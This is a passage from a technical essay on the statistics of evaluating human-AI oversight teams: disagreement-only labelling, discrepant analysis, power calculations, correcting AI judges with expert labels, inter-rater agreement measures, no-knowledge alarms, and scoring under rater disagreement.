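Tudi and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis the radiologists couldn't confidently establish, so that uncertain labels wouldn't distort the results. The accuracy figures therefore describe only clear cases. This is a problem for evaluating oversight, because organisations often want a human in the team for the difficult cases.

Performance can differ greatly between easy and difficult cases. Ndiaye and colleagues grouped findings by how much the observers disagreed about them. The AI scored 92.7% when there was little disagreement and 70.1% when there was a lot. One radiologist ranked ninth of 11 on the findings with little disagreement and first on those with a lot. This ranking is rough because the radiologists had read different sets of X-rays and the majority's answer is least reliable when the vote is close. Joslyn and colleagues object that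 disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty here, since the AI could make a simple finding look ambiguous by getting it wrong. Researchers could avoid this by having people outside the comparison rate each case's difficulty beforehand.

Researchers can work out how much the unresolved cases could change the result instead of discarding them. Suppose the doctors settle 940 of the 1,000 statements, and the team is right on 20 more of them than the AI checker. The team and the AI disagree on 15 of the other 60. The team's lead would shrink to 5 statements if the AI were right on all 15, and grow to 35 if the team were. The team therefore did better on this set of statements, however the unresolved ones turn out.

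If the team and the AI had differed on 30 of the unresolved statements, the team could be anywhere from 10 behind the AI to 50 ahead, and the company would need better evidence before choosing between them. The calculation assumes that each statement has a correct answer that the doctors failed to find, so it doesn't apply to statements that informed doctors could reasonably judge either way.

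## How can a small number of expert judgments go furthest?

The company with the medical chatbot planned to have three doctors read 1,000 statements. If it only wants to know whether the team is more accurate than the AI checker, the doctors can skip every statement on which the two gave the same verdict. On those statements the team and the AI are both right or both wrong, so the doctors' answer would change both scores equally and cancel out of the difference:

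gap = (cases only the team gets right − cases only the member gets right) / all cases

Suppose the team and the AI disagree on 100 of the 1,000 statements, and doctors who judge only those 100 side with the team on 60 and with the AI on 40. The team is then 20 statements ahead, or 2 percentage points across all 1,000. If each judgment took an hour, roughly what a comparison took in *GDPval*, judging only the disagreements would save each doctor 900 hours.

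The standard error of this gap is about 1 point, since √(100 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.01. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the team's lead. If the team and the AI were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test compares the lead with the typical lead after 100 tosses:

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant. The evidence here is borderline, because the exact probability of a lead this large in either direction in 100 coin tosses is 5.7%.

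Doctors also make mistakes, and those that favour neither side shrink the measured gap. If doctors err in this way on 20% of the disputed statements, the measured gap of 2 points is only 60% of the true gap, which is about 3.3 points. Correcting for this raises the standard error in the same proportion, so the evidence is no stronger. Errors that favour one side could reverse the result, as they did when experts shared the human's mistakes.

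Agreed cases also cancel when a missed error costs more than a false alarm, because the team and the member pay the same penalty on each of them. They do not always cancel when the measure is the F1 score. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items. The first calls all three positive and the second calls them negative, but only one is positive, so the second classifier is more accurate. Both call three of the other items positive and four negative. If the remaining three true positives are the items both called positive, the second classifier also has the higher F1 score, 0.86 against 0.80. If they are among the items both called negative, the first has the higher F1 score, 0.20 against 0.

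In tests on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, with 500 items per pair, labelling only the items on which the two classifiers disagreed left about a fifth of the F1 comparisons undecided: either classifier could still be ahead by 0.01 or more. Also labelling some of the items on which they agreed was enough to choose a classifier within 0.01 of the better one, and took about 75 labels per pair on average.

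*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) also points out that checking only the disagreements can't always show which judge does better on its worst group of cases. The doctors might find that the team is more accurate than the other judge on heart disease and less accurate on cancer, but they wouldn't know which subject has the lower accuracy without reading some statements on which the judges agree.

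### Why the shortcut cannot show that a team is good enough

In the chatbot example, the team and the AI could both be wrong on any number of the 900 statements they agreed on, from none to all, so the team's accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. The doctors' verdicts show that the team is more accurate than the AI, but not whether either is fit for use.

Medical researchers have often overlooked this limit. In discrepant analysis, they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. They then assume that the first two tests were correct wherever they agreed, and calculate the new test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

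The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows what goes wrong in an example with 220 people. The last two columns give the truth, which researchers would normally know only for the nine disputed results.

| New test | Older test | People | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
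| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test is right on eight of the nine disputed results, which correctly show that it is more accurate by 7 people in 220, or 3.2 points. But discrepant analysis would also put its sensitivity at 97.8% (45 of 46 people with the condition). Its true sensitivity is 86.3% (44 of 51), because both tests missed six people and nobody checked them. The disputed results also exaggerate the new test's relative advantage. The new test made one error on them and the older test made eight, but over all 220 people the totals were 8 and 15.

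The FDA tells manufacturers not to use results altered in this way. It knows of no scientifically valid method for estimating sensitivity and specificity from the disputed results alone, even when the third test is a reference standard. It points out that settling disputes by tossing a coin would also appear to improve agreement between the tests, because the revisions can only turn disagreements into agreements.

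Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) took the same view in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, which compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. They had an independent laboratory use a third test to check the 86 results that differed. It matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. They reported these counts but did not reclassify any results, because the third test had its own design and sensitivity and had been used only on disputed samples, which had also spent longer in storage.

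For rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, the new test found 172 of the 188 infections that the established test reported in newly collected samples, or 91.5%. Reclassifying infections using the third test's results would have raised this to 174 of 177, or 98.3%. The new test's manufacturer, which funded the study, would have had a higher figure to advertise.

Experts can read all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreed cases to estimate accuracy as well as the gap. The FDA accepts this design if the experts' verdicts qualify as a reference standard and the calculation accounts for the sampling. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from such data without assuming that the two tests err independently. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, however, call for further research on whether checking some agreed cases removes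 enough of the bias.

Suppose the doctors read 100 of the 900 agreed statements and find that the team and the AI were both wrong on 10. Each sampled statement represents nine, so both are probably wrong on about 90 of the 900. The estimated accuracy is 87% for the team and 85% for the AI, each with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The standard error of the gap is still about 1 point. The doctors have read 200 statements instead of 1,000. If the company shuffles the agreed and disputed statements together, the doctors can't tell which verdicts are in dispute.

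### How many cases the comparison needs

If the team's true advantage is 2 points, a study with 1,000 cases and 10% disagreement has only about an even chance of finding it. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance, known as 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of cases they need is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here *d* is the share of cases on which the team and the member disagree, and *g* is the gap to detect. With *d* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.02, the study needs about 1,950 cases, of which experts would read about 195. Detecting a 1-point gap at the same disagreement rate takes about 7,840 cases. If the experts err on 20% of the disagreements, the 2-point gap shrinks to 1.2 points in their verdicts, and the number of cases needed rises from about 1,950 to about 5,440.

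To show complementarity, the team must pass one test against the human and another against the AI. Testing it only against the higher-scoring member is risky, since that member may not really be the better one. The significance threshold needs no adjustment for running two tests, because the team has to pass both, and a team that is no better than one of its members can pass the test against that member only by luck.

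The team must pass two tests to show that it beats both members. If each test has 80% power, the chance of passing both may be as low as 60%. Planning each test for 90% power raises that minimum to 80%. This takes about 2,600 cases if the team disagrees with each member on 10% of them and has a 2-point advantage over each.

The same expert labels can serve both tests. If the team always adopts either the human's or the AI's verdict, all three agree whenever the human and the AI do, so experts need to read only the cases where those two disagree. A team that discusses its cases may overturn a verdict its members share, and experts must also read the cases where it does.

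### Ratings by the same person or of the same case

These calculations treat every case as separate evidence. That may be wrong if 20 nurses each judge 50 of the chatbot's statements with the AI's help. Some nurses will use the AI better than others, so two results from the same nurse will tend to be more alike than results from different nurses. A common approximation divides the number of judgments by

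1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same person. With 50 judgments each and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, and 1,000 judgments provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1 point to almost 1.9, and z falls from 2.0 to 1.1. Spreading the statements over 40 nurses would help, making them worth about 450 independent judgments.

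Several ratings of one case cause a similar problem. If five nurses judge each of 200 statements, the company has 1,000 judgments, but all five may make the same mistake on a misleading statement. Recruiting more nurses would improve the estimate for those 200 statements but show little about others.

Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from their data and measures how much the result varies. They should sample by nurse, keeping each nurse's judgments together, or by statement if the statements repeat instead. If both repeat, the analysis has to allow for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies the same principle to comparisons of AI models by keeping the two models' answers to each question together. McNemar's test allows for the team and the member judging the same case, but not for any of these other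 connections between judgments.

### Using an AI judge to stretch expert labels

An organisation may have far more cases than experts can read, and may want to know the team's accuracy as well as its lead. It could have an AI outside the team mark all the team's verdicts as right or wrong, but the AI's marks may be too generous or too strict. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of expert labels to measure that bias and remove it:

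estimated accuracy = judge's average on the unlabelled cases + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the labelled cases

Each mark is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for any number of expert labels, though it may still be imprecise.

Suppose an AI judge approves 84% of 10,000 team verdicts that no expert has read. Experts label another 400 and find 360 correct, or 90%. The judge approves 340 of those 400, or 85%, because it rejects 30 correct verdicts and accepts 10 incorrect ones. Its approval rate is 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate of the team's accuracy is 84 + 5 = 89%.

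| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 expert labels alone | 90% | 1.5 points |
| AI judge with the correction | 89% | 1.6 points |
| Weighted average of the two | 89.5% | 1.25 points |

The correction by itself is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge, because the researchers must also use the 400 cases to estimate the judge's bias. The weighted average is more precise, matching an estimate from about 570 expert labels. It gives the corrected estimate a weight of about 0.45, which the researchers calculate from how closely the judge's marks follow the experts'.

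However many AI judgments are added, they can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between the AI judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this limit holds for any unbiased method with yes-or-no marks and randomly chosen cases, unless the method uses information about the cases themselves. They also proved that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the judged system is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

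This limit matters for oversight because people build teams to judge better than any available AI, so an AI judge that marks the team's work will often be less accurate than the team. Many judges also save far fewer labels than the limit allows. Suppose the team is right on 90% of cases. A judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but saves no labels. A judge that catches every wrong verdict and rejects an equal number of correct ones agrees with the experts just as often, but it makes each expert label worth up to 1.8 labels used without a judge.

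In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that a model judge more than halved the number of expert labels needed only when strong models judged much weaker ones or, by a small margin, when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks. The reduction could be larger on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, but this may not help an oversight team, whose task is already checking.

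An AI judge can also help by reading all the disagreements while experts read a random share. If the experts side with the team 60% of the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the disagreements whichever side is right, each expert label is worth at best about 1.5 labels without the judge. If the judge is right on 70%, each is worth about 1.2. Disagreements are likely to be among the hardest cases, so researchers should measure the judge's accuracy on them separately.

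### Correcting the judge for each party

An uncorrected AI judge may rank the parties in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues consider several systems answering yes-or-no questions, where each system is right whenever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. The best system is right on the most questions that the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score.

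*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that an AI judge that errs at the same rates on both parties' work only rescales the measured gap between them. If the rates differ, the measured gap is biased, and collecting more AI judgments makes the biased result look more certain without correcting it.

Correcting the team's score using the judge's error rates on the member's verdicts can give the wrong result. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the member's correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. If the member is 80% accurate, the judge approves 78% of its verdicts. The standard correction subtracts 30% from this approval rate and divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates, which gives the right accuracy, (78 − 30) / 60 = 80%. Now suppose the team is 85% accurate but explains its verdicts in an unfamiliar way, so the judge accepts only 80% of its correct verdicts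 and still accepts 30% of its incorrect ones. The judge then approves 72.5% of the team's verdicts, and the member's correction turns this into about 71%, which makes the team appear 9 points worse than the member although it is 5 points better.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. He scored an AI judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models when the judge's error rates differ this much can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each system, which uses up some of the labels that a shared correction was meant to save.

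Correcting an LLM judge's bias takes more expert labels when the judge is less accurate. According to a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that is right 55% of the time needs about 40 times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time before the correction is sure to reduce the bias.

### Calibrating judges with few labels

When labels are very scarce, accepting a little bias may give a more accurate estimate overall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range. For example, if experts identified 50 failures and the judge caught 40 of them, the method would consider only detection rates between roughly 72% and 85%. The range narrows with more labels.

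This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that handled cases separately by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The improvements were largest when labels were fewest. The researchers set each range to have about a 75% chance of containing the judge's true error rate, and the estimate can be biased when the true rate falls outside the range.

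Labels can also show how much to trust each of several AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping a whole panel of judges with keeping only the most accurate few. After calibration with labelled cases, the full panel usually gave better probabilities. On one benchmark, an error score that heavily penalises confident mistakes was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can be useful, because reversing its votes makes them right 70% of the time.

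But Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, over 900 labelled cases in that example. Before calibration, removing weak judges could improve accuracy. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) emphasises that each added judge increases the number of labels needed, both to learn how to combine the votes and to check that the combination works. An organisation with 50 expert labels can't learn reliable weights for 174 judges, and may do better with a few.

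An AI judge doesn't always reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested prediction-powered estimates of workers' ratings on occupational tasks. The estimates typically varied as much as those from human labels alone, and their intervals were wider at every number of labels tested. Calibration removed nearly all of the judges' average bias in estimating how many responses workers would accept, but a constant fitted to the human labels did about as well without an AI judge. Removing the average bias therefore doesn't show that the judge contributed anything.

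### When experts can only rule answers out

When specialists can only say whether one randomly chosen option is correct, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a "yes" provides the full answer. The questions that get a "no" provide an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

*K* is the number of options, and *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI chose something other than the rejected option. In the earlier example, with four options and a *q* of 90%, this gives 70%.

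A ruled-out option is less informative than a full answer. It takes 1 + (K − 2) / A ruled-out options to match the precision of one full answer, where *A* is the system's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9. Suppose specialists judge whether a given option is correct on 400 questions. They should confirm the option about 100 times, which gives 100 full answers, and reject it about 300 times, which is equivalent to about 78 more. If the researchers weight the two sets by their precision, the total is equivalent to about 178 full answers.

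The method can also compare a team with a member, and questions on which they chose the same option cancel out too. Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 1,000 four-option questions. They rule out only the member's choice on 30 questions and only the team's on 20. The team's estimated lead in accuracy is 3 × (30 − 20) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, so this is weak evidence that the team is more accurate.

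The calculation depends on choosing the option at random. If specialists picked which option to reject, they might choose obviously wrong ones that neither the team nor the member would select, and the accuracy estimates for both would be too high. Their rejections also have to be reliable. If a specialist wrongly rejects the correct option on a question that only the team got right, the mistake counts against the team three times.

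## What does agreement between raters show?

Agreement is easy to calculate once raters have given their verdicts, so organisations without an answer key often report it as a sign of quality. It shows how likely another rater is to give the same verdict. It also limits how accurate the raters can be, but it can't show that they are right.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict, pass or flag. It can be high because both raters pass nearly everything. Two raters who each flagged 5% of outputs at random, without reading them, would agree on 90.5% on average (95% × 95% + 5% × 5%).

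Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement of this kind:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out their actual numbers of passes and flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

The two pairs of raters below both agree on 90 of 100 outputs.

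| | Both pass | Only one rater flags | Both flag | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags are rare | 90 | 5 + 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Flags are common | 45 | 5 + 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

The first pair of raters, who rarely flag outputs, never flag the same one. Their negative kappa is useful because it indicates that a second rater would not reproduce the first one's flags, which the 90% agreement hides. But it doesn't show that the raters are inaccurate. If all 100 outputs are sound, each rater has raised five false alarms and is 95% accurate. If the ten flagged outputs are the only faulty ones, each rater is still 95% accurate but has missed half of the faulty outputs. The second pair's kappa of 0.80 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both raters could be wrong on all 90 outputs they agree on.

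Kappa also depends on how common faulty outputs are, so comparing kappas from different tasks can be misleading. Suppose two raters err independently on 5% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. They agree on 90.5% of outputs however many are faulty. If half the outputs are faulty, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are faulty, it falls to 0.45, although the raters are just as accurate. Publishing the full table of verdicts avoids much of this confusion, because readers can see how often the raters agreed on flags and on passes.

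Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same output, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. On a pass-or-flag task, two ratings disagree by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The raters with rare flags gave 190 passes and 10 flags between them. Two of those ratings picked at random would differ 9.5% of the time, but the raters differed on 10% of outputs, so alpha is about −0.05. For the other pair, alpha is 0.80. Alpha and kappa are almost identical here, but alpha can also handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which a difference between 1 and 5 should count more than one between 4 and 5.

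### How AI assistance inflates agreement

Two independent raters who are each 70% accurate on a yes-no task agree on 58% of cases. They are both right on 49% (70% × 70%) and both wrong on 9% (30% × 30%).

Now suppose each rater copies an AI's answer 80% of the time and judges the rest alone. The AI is also 70% accurate, and its errors are independent of theirs. Both raters copy it on 64% of cases, where they always agree. On the other 36%, at least one of them answers alone, and they agree 58% of the time. Their overall agreement is therefore 64% + 36% × 58%, or about 85%.

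| | Raters working alone | Raters copying the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between the raters | 58% | 85% |
| Both raters wrong | 9% | 22% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 84% | 74% |
| Agreement of each rater with the AI | 58% | 92% |

The raters are no more accurate than before, and their agreement is now weaker evidence that an answer is right. Correcting for chance doesn't help. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the raters and the AI err equally often on both, kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.70, because copying raises kappa just as two people independently finding the right answer would.

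In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them even when they were wrong, which makes people agree more. Discussion can also increase agreement, since a team that talks until everyone agrees will always report full agreement.

An organisation can check for copying by comparing assisted raters with people who never saw the AI's output. In this example, an assisted rater and an unassisted one still agree on 58% of cases. If the assistance had raised accuracy to 80%, they would agree on 62%. The check relies on the unassisted people making different mistakes from the AI, and detecting a 4-point difference takes many cases.

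### What agreement proves about accuracy

On a yes-no question with a correct answer, one of two judges who disagree must be right and the other wrong. Suppose they agree on a share *g* of the cases. Each disagreement adds one correct answer to their combined total, and each agreement adds two or none. This gives two limits that hold whether or not their errors are independent:

1 − g ≤ sum of their accuracies ≤ 1 + g

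difference between their accuracies ≤ 1 − g

Two judges who agree on 75% of cases can't both be 90% accurate, because their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. It could be as low as 12.5%, if they are wrong every time they agree. If they agree on everything, they are equally accurate, but that accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The limit on the difference is the most a team could gain over the AI. If a team gives the same verdict as the AI on 97% of cases, its accuracy can't differ from the AI's by more than 3 percentage points. An organisation that needs a gain of 5 points can reject that team without paying an expert to judge any cases.

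With more than two possible answers, both judges can be wrong when they disagree, so their accuracies might add up to less than 1 − *g*. The two upper limits still hold.

### Alarms that need no answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this kind of reasoning. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then checks whether all the judges could meet that minimum under any possible mix of correct answers. If they couldn't, at least one judge must have fallen short.

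The demonstration uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test of language models. Two judges, GPT-4 and a panel of the test's creators, each decided whether answer A was better, B was better, or the two were tied. The alarm uses only the number of times each judge gave each verdict. There are 351 ways to divide the 25 correct verdicts among the three options, and the table shows one of them.

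| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| One possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the panel could get right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could get right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

Suppose the user requires both judges to be at least 70% accurate on every label. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it would fall below 70% if A were better in more than 5 cases. The panel chose B 10 times, which allows at most 14 cases where B is better. GPT-4 declared 3 ties, which allows at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23 cases, but there are 25, so no answer key lets both judges pass and the alarm goes off.

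Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% would trigger the alarm in this example. That figure appears to be wrong, because with the key in the table both judges could be right on at least two thirds of the cases under every label. The method still works, but the example is weaker evidence against the judges than the published figure suggests.

Totals can also hide disagreements. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 100 outputs, but never the same ones. An alarm that compares only their totals won't go off. But the judges disagree on every output, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) that an alarm can catch such cases by comparing the judges' answers item by item.

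If the questions have correct answers, the alarm never goes off by mistake. But it can't show which judge fell short, and it can't detect judges who agree on a wrong answer. So when the alarm doesn't go off, that is only weak evidence that the judges are accurate, especially if they are AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

An alarm may also mean that the questions have no single correct answer. Human experts agreed with one another on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. If every comparison has a correct answer, their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report such a limit. If an expert panel supplies the key, researchers can also add its answers to the calculation as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after they do this, the panel may be wrong.

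### When a rater finds two answers reasonable

Some raters disagree only because they have to choose one answer on the form when they find two reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because the rater lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, or because the instructions define a word like "toxic" too loosely.

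Suppose 100 people read a comment. Forty think it can only be called toxic, 30 think it can only be called not toxic, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If the form accepts only one answer, the result depends on which answer the last 30 choose.

| What the 30 undecided people answer | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "toxic" | 70 | 30 |
| Half and half | 55 | 45 |
| Always "not toxic" | 40 | 60 |

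The majority answer changes even though nobody's view of the comment has changed. An AI judge could assess the comment exactly as these people do and still be marked wrong, because it answers "toxic" when in doubt and they answer "not toxic". Another judge could match their answers for the wrong reasons. Guerdan and colleagues proved that single answers can't show which answers people found reasonable unless the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. On a yes-no task, a third option such as "maybe" is enough if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

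AI models differ widely in how often they would accept more than one answer. In one task, models judged whether a text was fluent. When a model answered "not fluent", it would also have accepted "fluent" an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

Guerdan and colleagues extended their earlier toxicity experiment to nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including relevance and factual consistency. On practical tasks, such as deciding which outputs to block, judges selected by comparing single answers performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing all reasonable answers.

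That figure is the largest loss the researchers found, and it depends partly on simulation. The human raters in these datasets each gave a single answer, with no record of which other answers they would have accepted, so the researchers simulated a range of possibilities based on how the AI models behaved. If people rarely find two answers reasonable, the loss is smaller.

### How pooled labels make AI judges look as good as people

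Even when raters have no "maybe" option, researchers can combine several people's ratings of each item into one label, usually the median or majority rating. They often measure how well an AI agrees with this pooled label and how well the people agree with one another. If the AI's agreement is higher, the AI seems to be a better judge than a person.

Comparing an AI's agreement with a pooled label to people's agreement with one another favours the AI, because a pooled label is less erratic than one person's rating. Suppose ten people are each 70% accurate on a yes-no task and err independently. Any two of them agree on 58% of cases. The majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time, so an independent judge who is 70% accurate will agree with it on about 66% of cases. An AI as accurate as each person would therefore score 66% while the people score 58%. The tenth person would also score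 66% if compared with the same majority.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairer comparison on three software engineering tasks. It measures how well each human rater agreed with the median of the others. The table shows some of the results as values of Krippendorff's alpha. A commit message is a programmer's short note describing a change to a program, and the raters scored how well it explained the reason for the change. "Disputed" messages are those on which the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale.

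| | AI with the pooled label | People with one another | One person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The AI appears to beat the people in all three rows when we compare the first two columns. Against the last column, it falls behind in the first two rows, though the difference in readability was not statistically significant. On disputed messages, its lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06, and the smaller lead was not significant either. In a separate comparison with individual raters, the AI still had a small but significant lead on these messages.

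Selecting disputed items creates another bias. Suppose two people give a code summary scores of 2 and 5, and a third gives it a 3. The third score is closer to each of the others than they are to each other. If researchers choose summaries because two people disagreed about them, those two will look unreliable, and almost anyone whose scores weren't used in the selection will look better.

He and colleagues showed this by putting a person in the AI's place. Three people had rated how adequately each summary described its code. The researchers selected the summaries on which two of them disagreed and scored the third person as if that person were the AI judge. The third person seemed to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python programs. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way on the same summaries, led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python, so its lead doesn't show that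 it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, didn't consistently agree with the pooled labels more than the older AI judges did. On code readability they scored between 0.17 and 0.19, well below a person's 0.40. But two methods that combine several AI verdicts scored 0.46 and 0.52 on the same task, and in one check the higher-scoring method was significantly ahead of the people. Some AI judges may be better than a typical rater at predicting a panel's labels. That wouldn't show that they are better at recognising readable code, because the nine students on the panel barely agreed about what was readable.

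The same bias can favor an oversight team if researchers score the team against a pooled label but compare that score with how well people agree with one another. Researchers should score the team and its members against the same outside raters. They should also use a separate group to select disputed cases, so that nobody's score depends on having caused a case to be selected.

He and colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of disputed items. That may be a sensible precaution, but their results don't show that a person would settle those items better than an AI.

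### Three ways to score when people disagree

Researchers can score a judge against the distribution of human answers instead of a single correct answer. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a judge that gives a 60% probability scores perfectly, while one that gives 100% loses points for overconfidence. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions when raters have picked only one answer per item. In their experiments, this worked much better than comparing majority answers, and nearly as well as their preferred method as long as people seldom found two answers reasonable.

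A distribution of ratings reflects mistakes as well as opinions. If 10% of raters misread the comment, a judge has to predict their misreading to get a perfect score. The distribution also depends on who took part, so a panel of students may produce a different target from a panel of parents. And a team usually has to decide whether to release an output, so it also needs a rule for turning an estimate of how opinions divide into a decision.

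Scoring against individual ratings can also hide the disputed cases. He et al. propose a score that is 0 for a judge who answers at random and 1 for a judge whose ratings are as close to individual people's ratings as those are to one another. Items get more weight when people agree on them. If random ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, an item that three people all rate 5 has a weight of 2. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get a weight of about 0.67. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get none, because they differ more from one another than random ratings would differ from them. This is a reasonable way to rank judges on clear cases, but disputed items made up half of the commit messages and received only 17% of the weight, so a judge could do badly on them with little effect on its score.

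Accepting several answers avoids penalising a judge for a reasonable choice. In the example with 100 people, 70 consider "toxic" reasonable and 60 consider "not toxic" reasonable. If an answer is acceptable when at least half the people find it reasonable, both answers are acceptable, and the team and the AI are each scored as correct whichever they choose. Such cases can't show which is the better judge, so the comparison depends on the remaining cases. If the threshold is too low, almost every answer becomes acceptable and real mistakes are scored as correct.

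Giving every reasonable answer takes raters more effort than giving just one. Guerdan and colleagues found that organisations with existing single-answer ratings may not have to re-rate every item. They used 100 pairs of ratings, in which a rater gave a single answer and then every answer that seemed reasonable, to estimate how the two were related. Selecting AI judges with this estimate worked almost as well as selecting them with the full set of answers for every item.

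Organisations can also define the standard before anyone judges the cases. For example, a website might decide to block any comment that at least a third of its readers would consider toxic. Raters would then be making a mistake if they ignored the rule, but not if they applied it correctly while disagreeing with it. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists who rated mental health responses had incompatible priorities. A clinic would have to state which priority comes first before its raters could be right or wrong.

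The choice of standard can decide which judge is more accurate. Suppose a team and an AI judge 1,000 comments and disagree on 40, all of which the team flags and the AI passes. Each of these comments seems toxic to 40% of readers. The AI is right on all 40 if the majority's view counts as correct, but the team is right on all 40 under the website's rule, so either one can come out 4 percentage points more accurate than the other.

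### Are people the authority on their own values?

Some judgments are about what a person wants. If someone says a letter drafted in their name is too formal for their taste, it seems odd to reply that an AI knows better. One view is that people are by definition the authority on their own values, so a human should always have the final say on questions of value, however capable AI becomes.

If a person's verdict is correct by definition, no team can be more accurate than that person, so complementarity is impossible. An AI could still save time by predicting the verdict. Asking whether a team improves on a person's judgment of their own values only makes sense if the person can sometimes be wrong about them.

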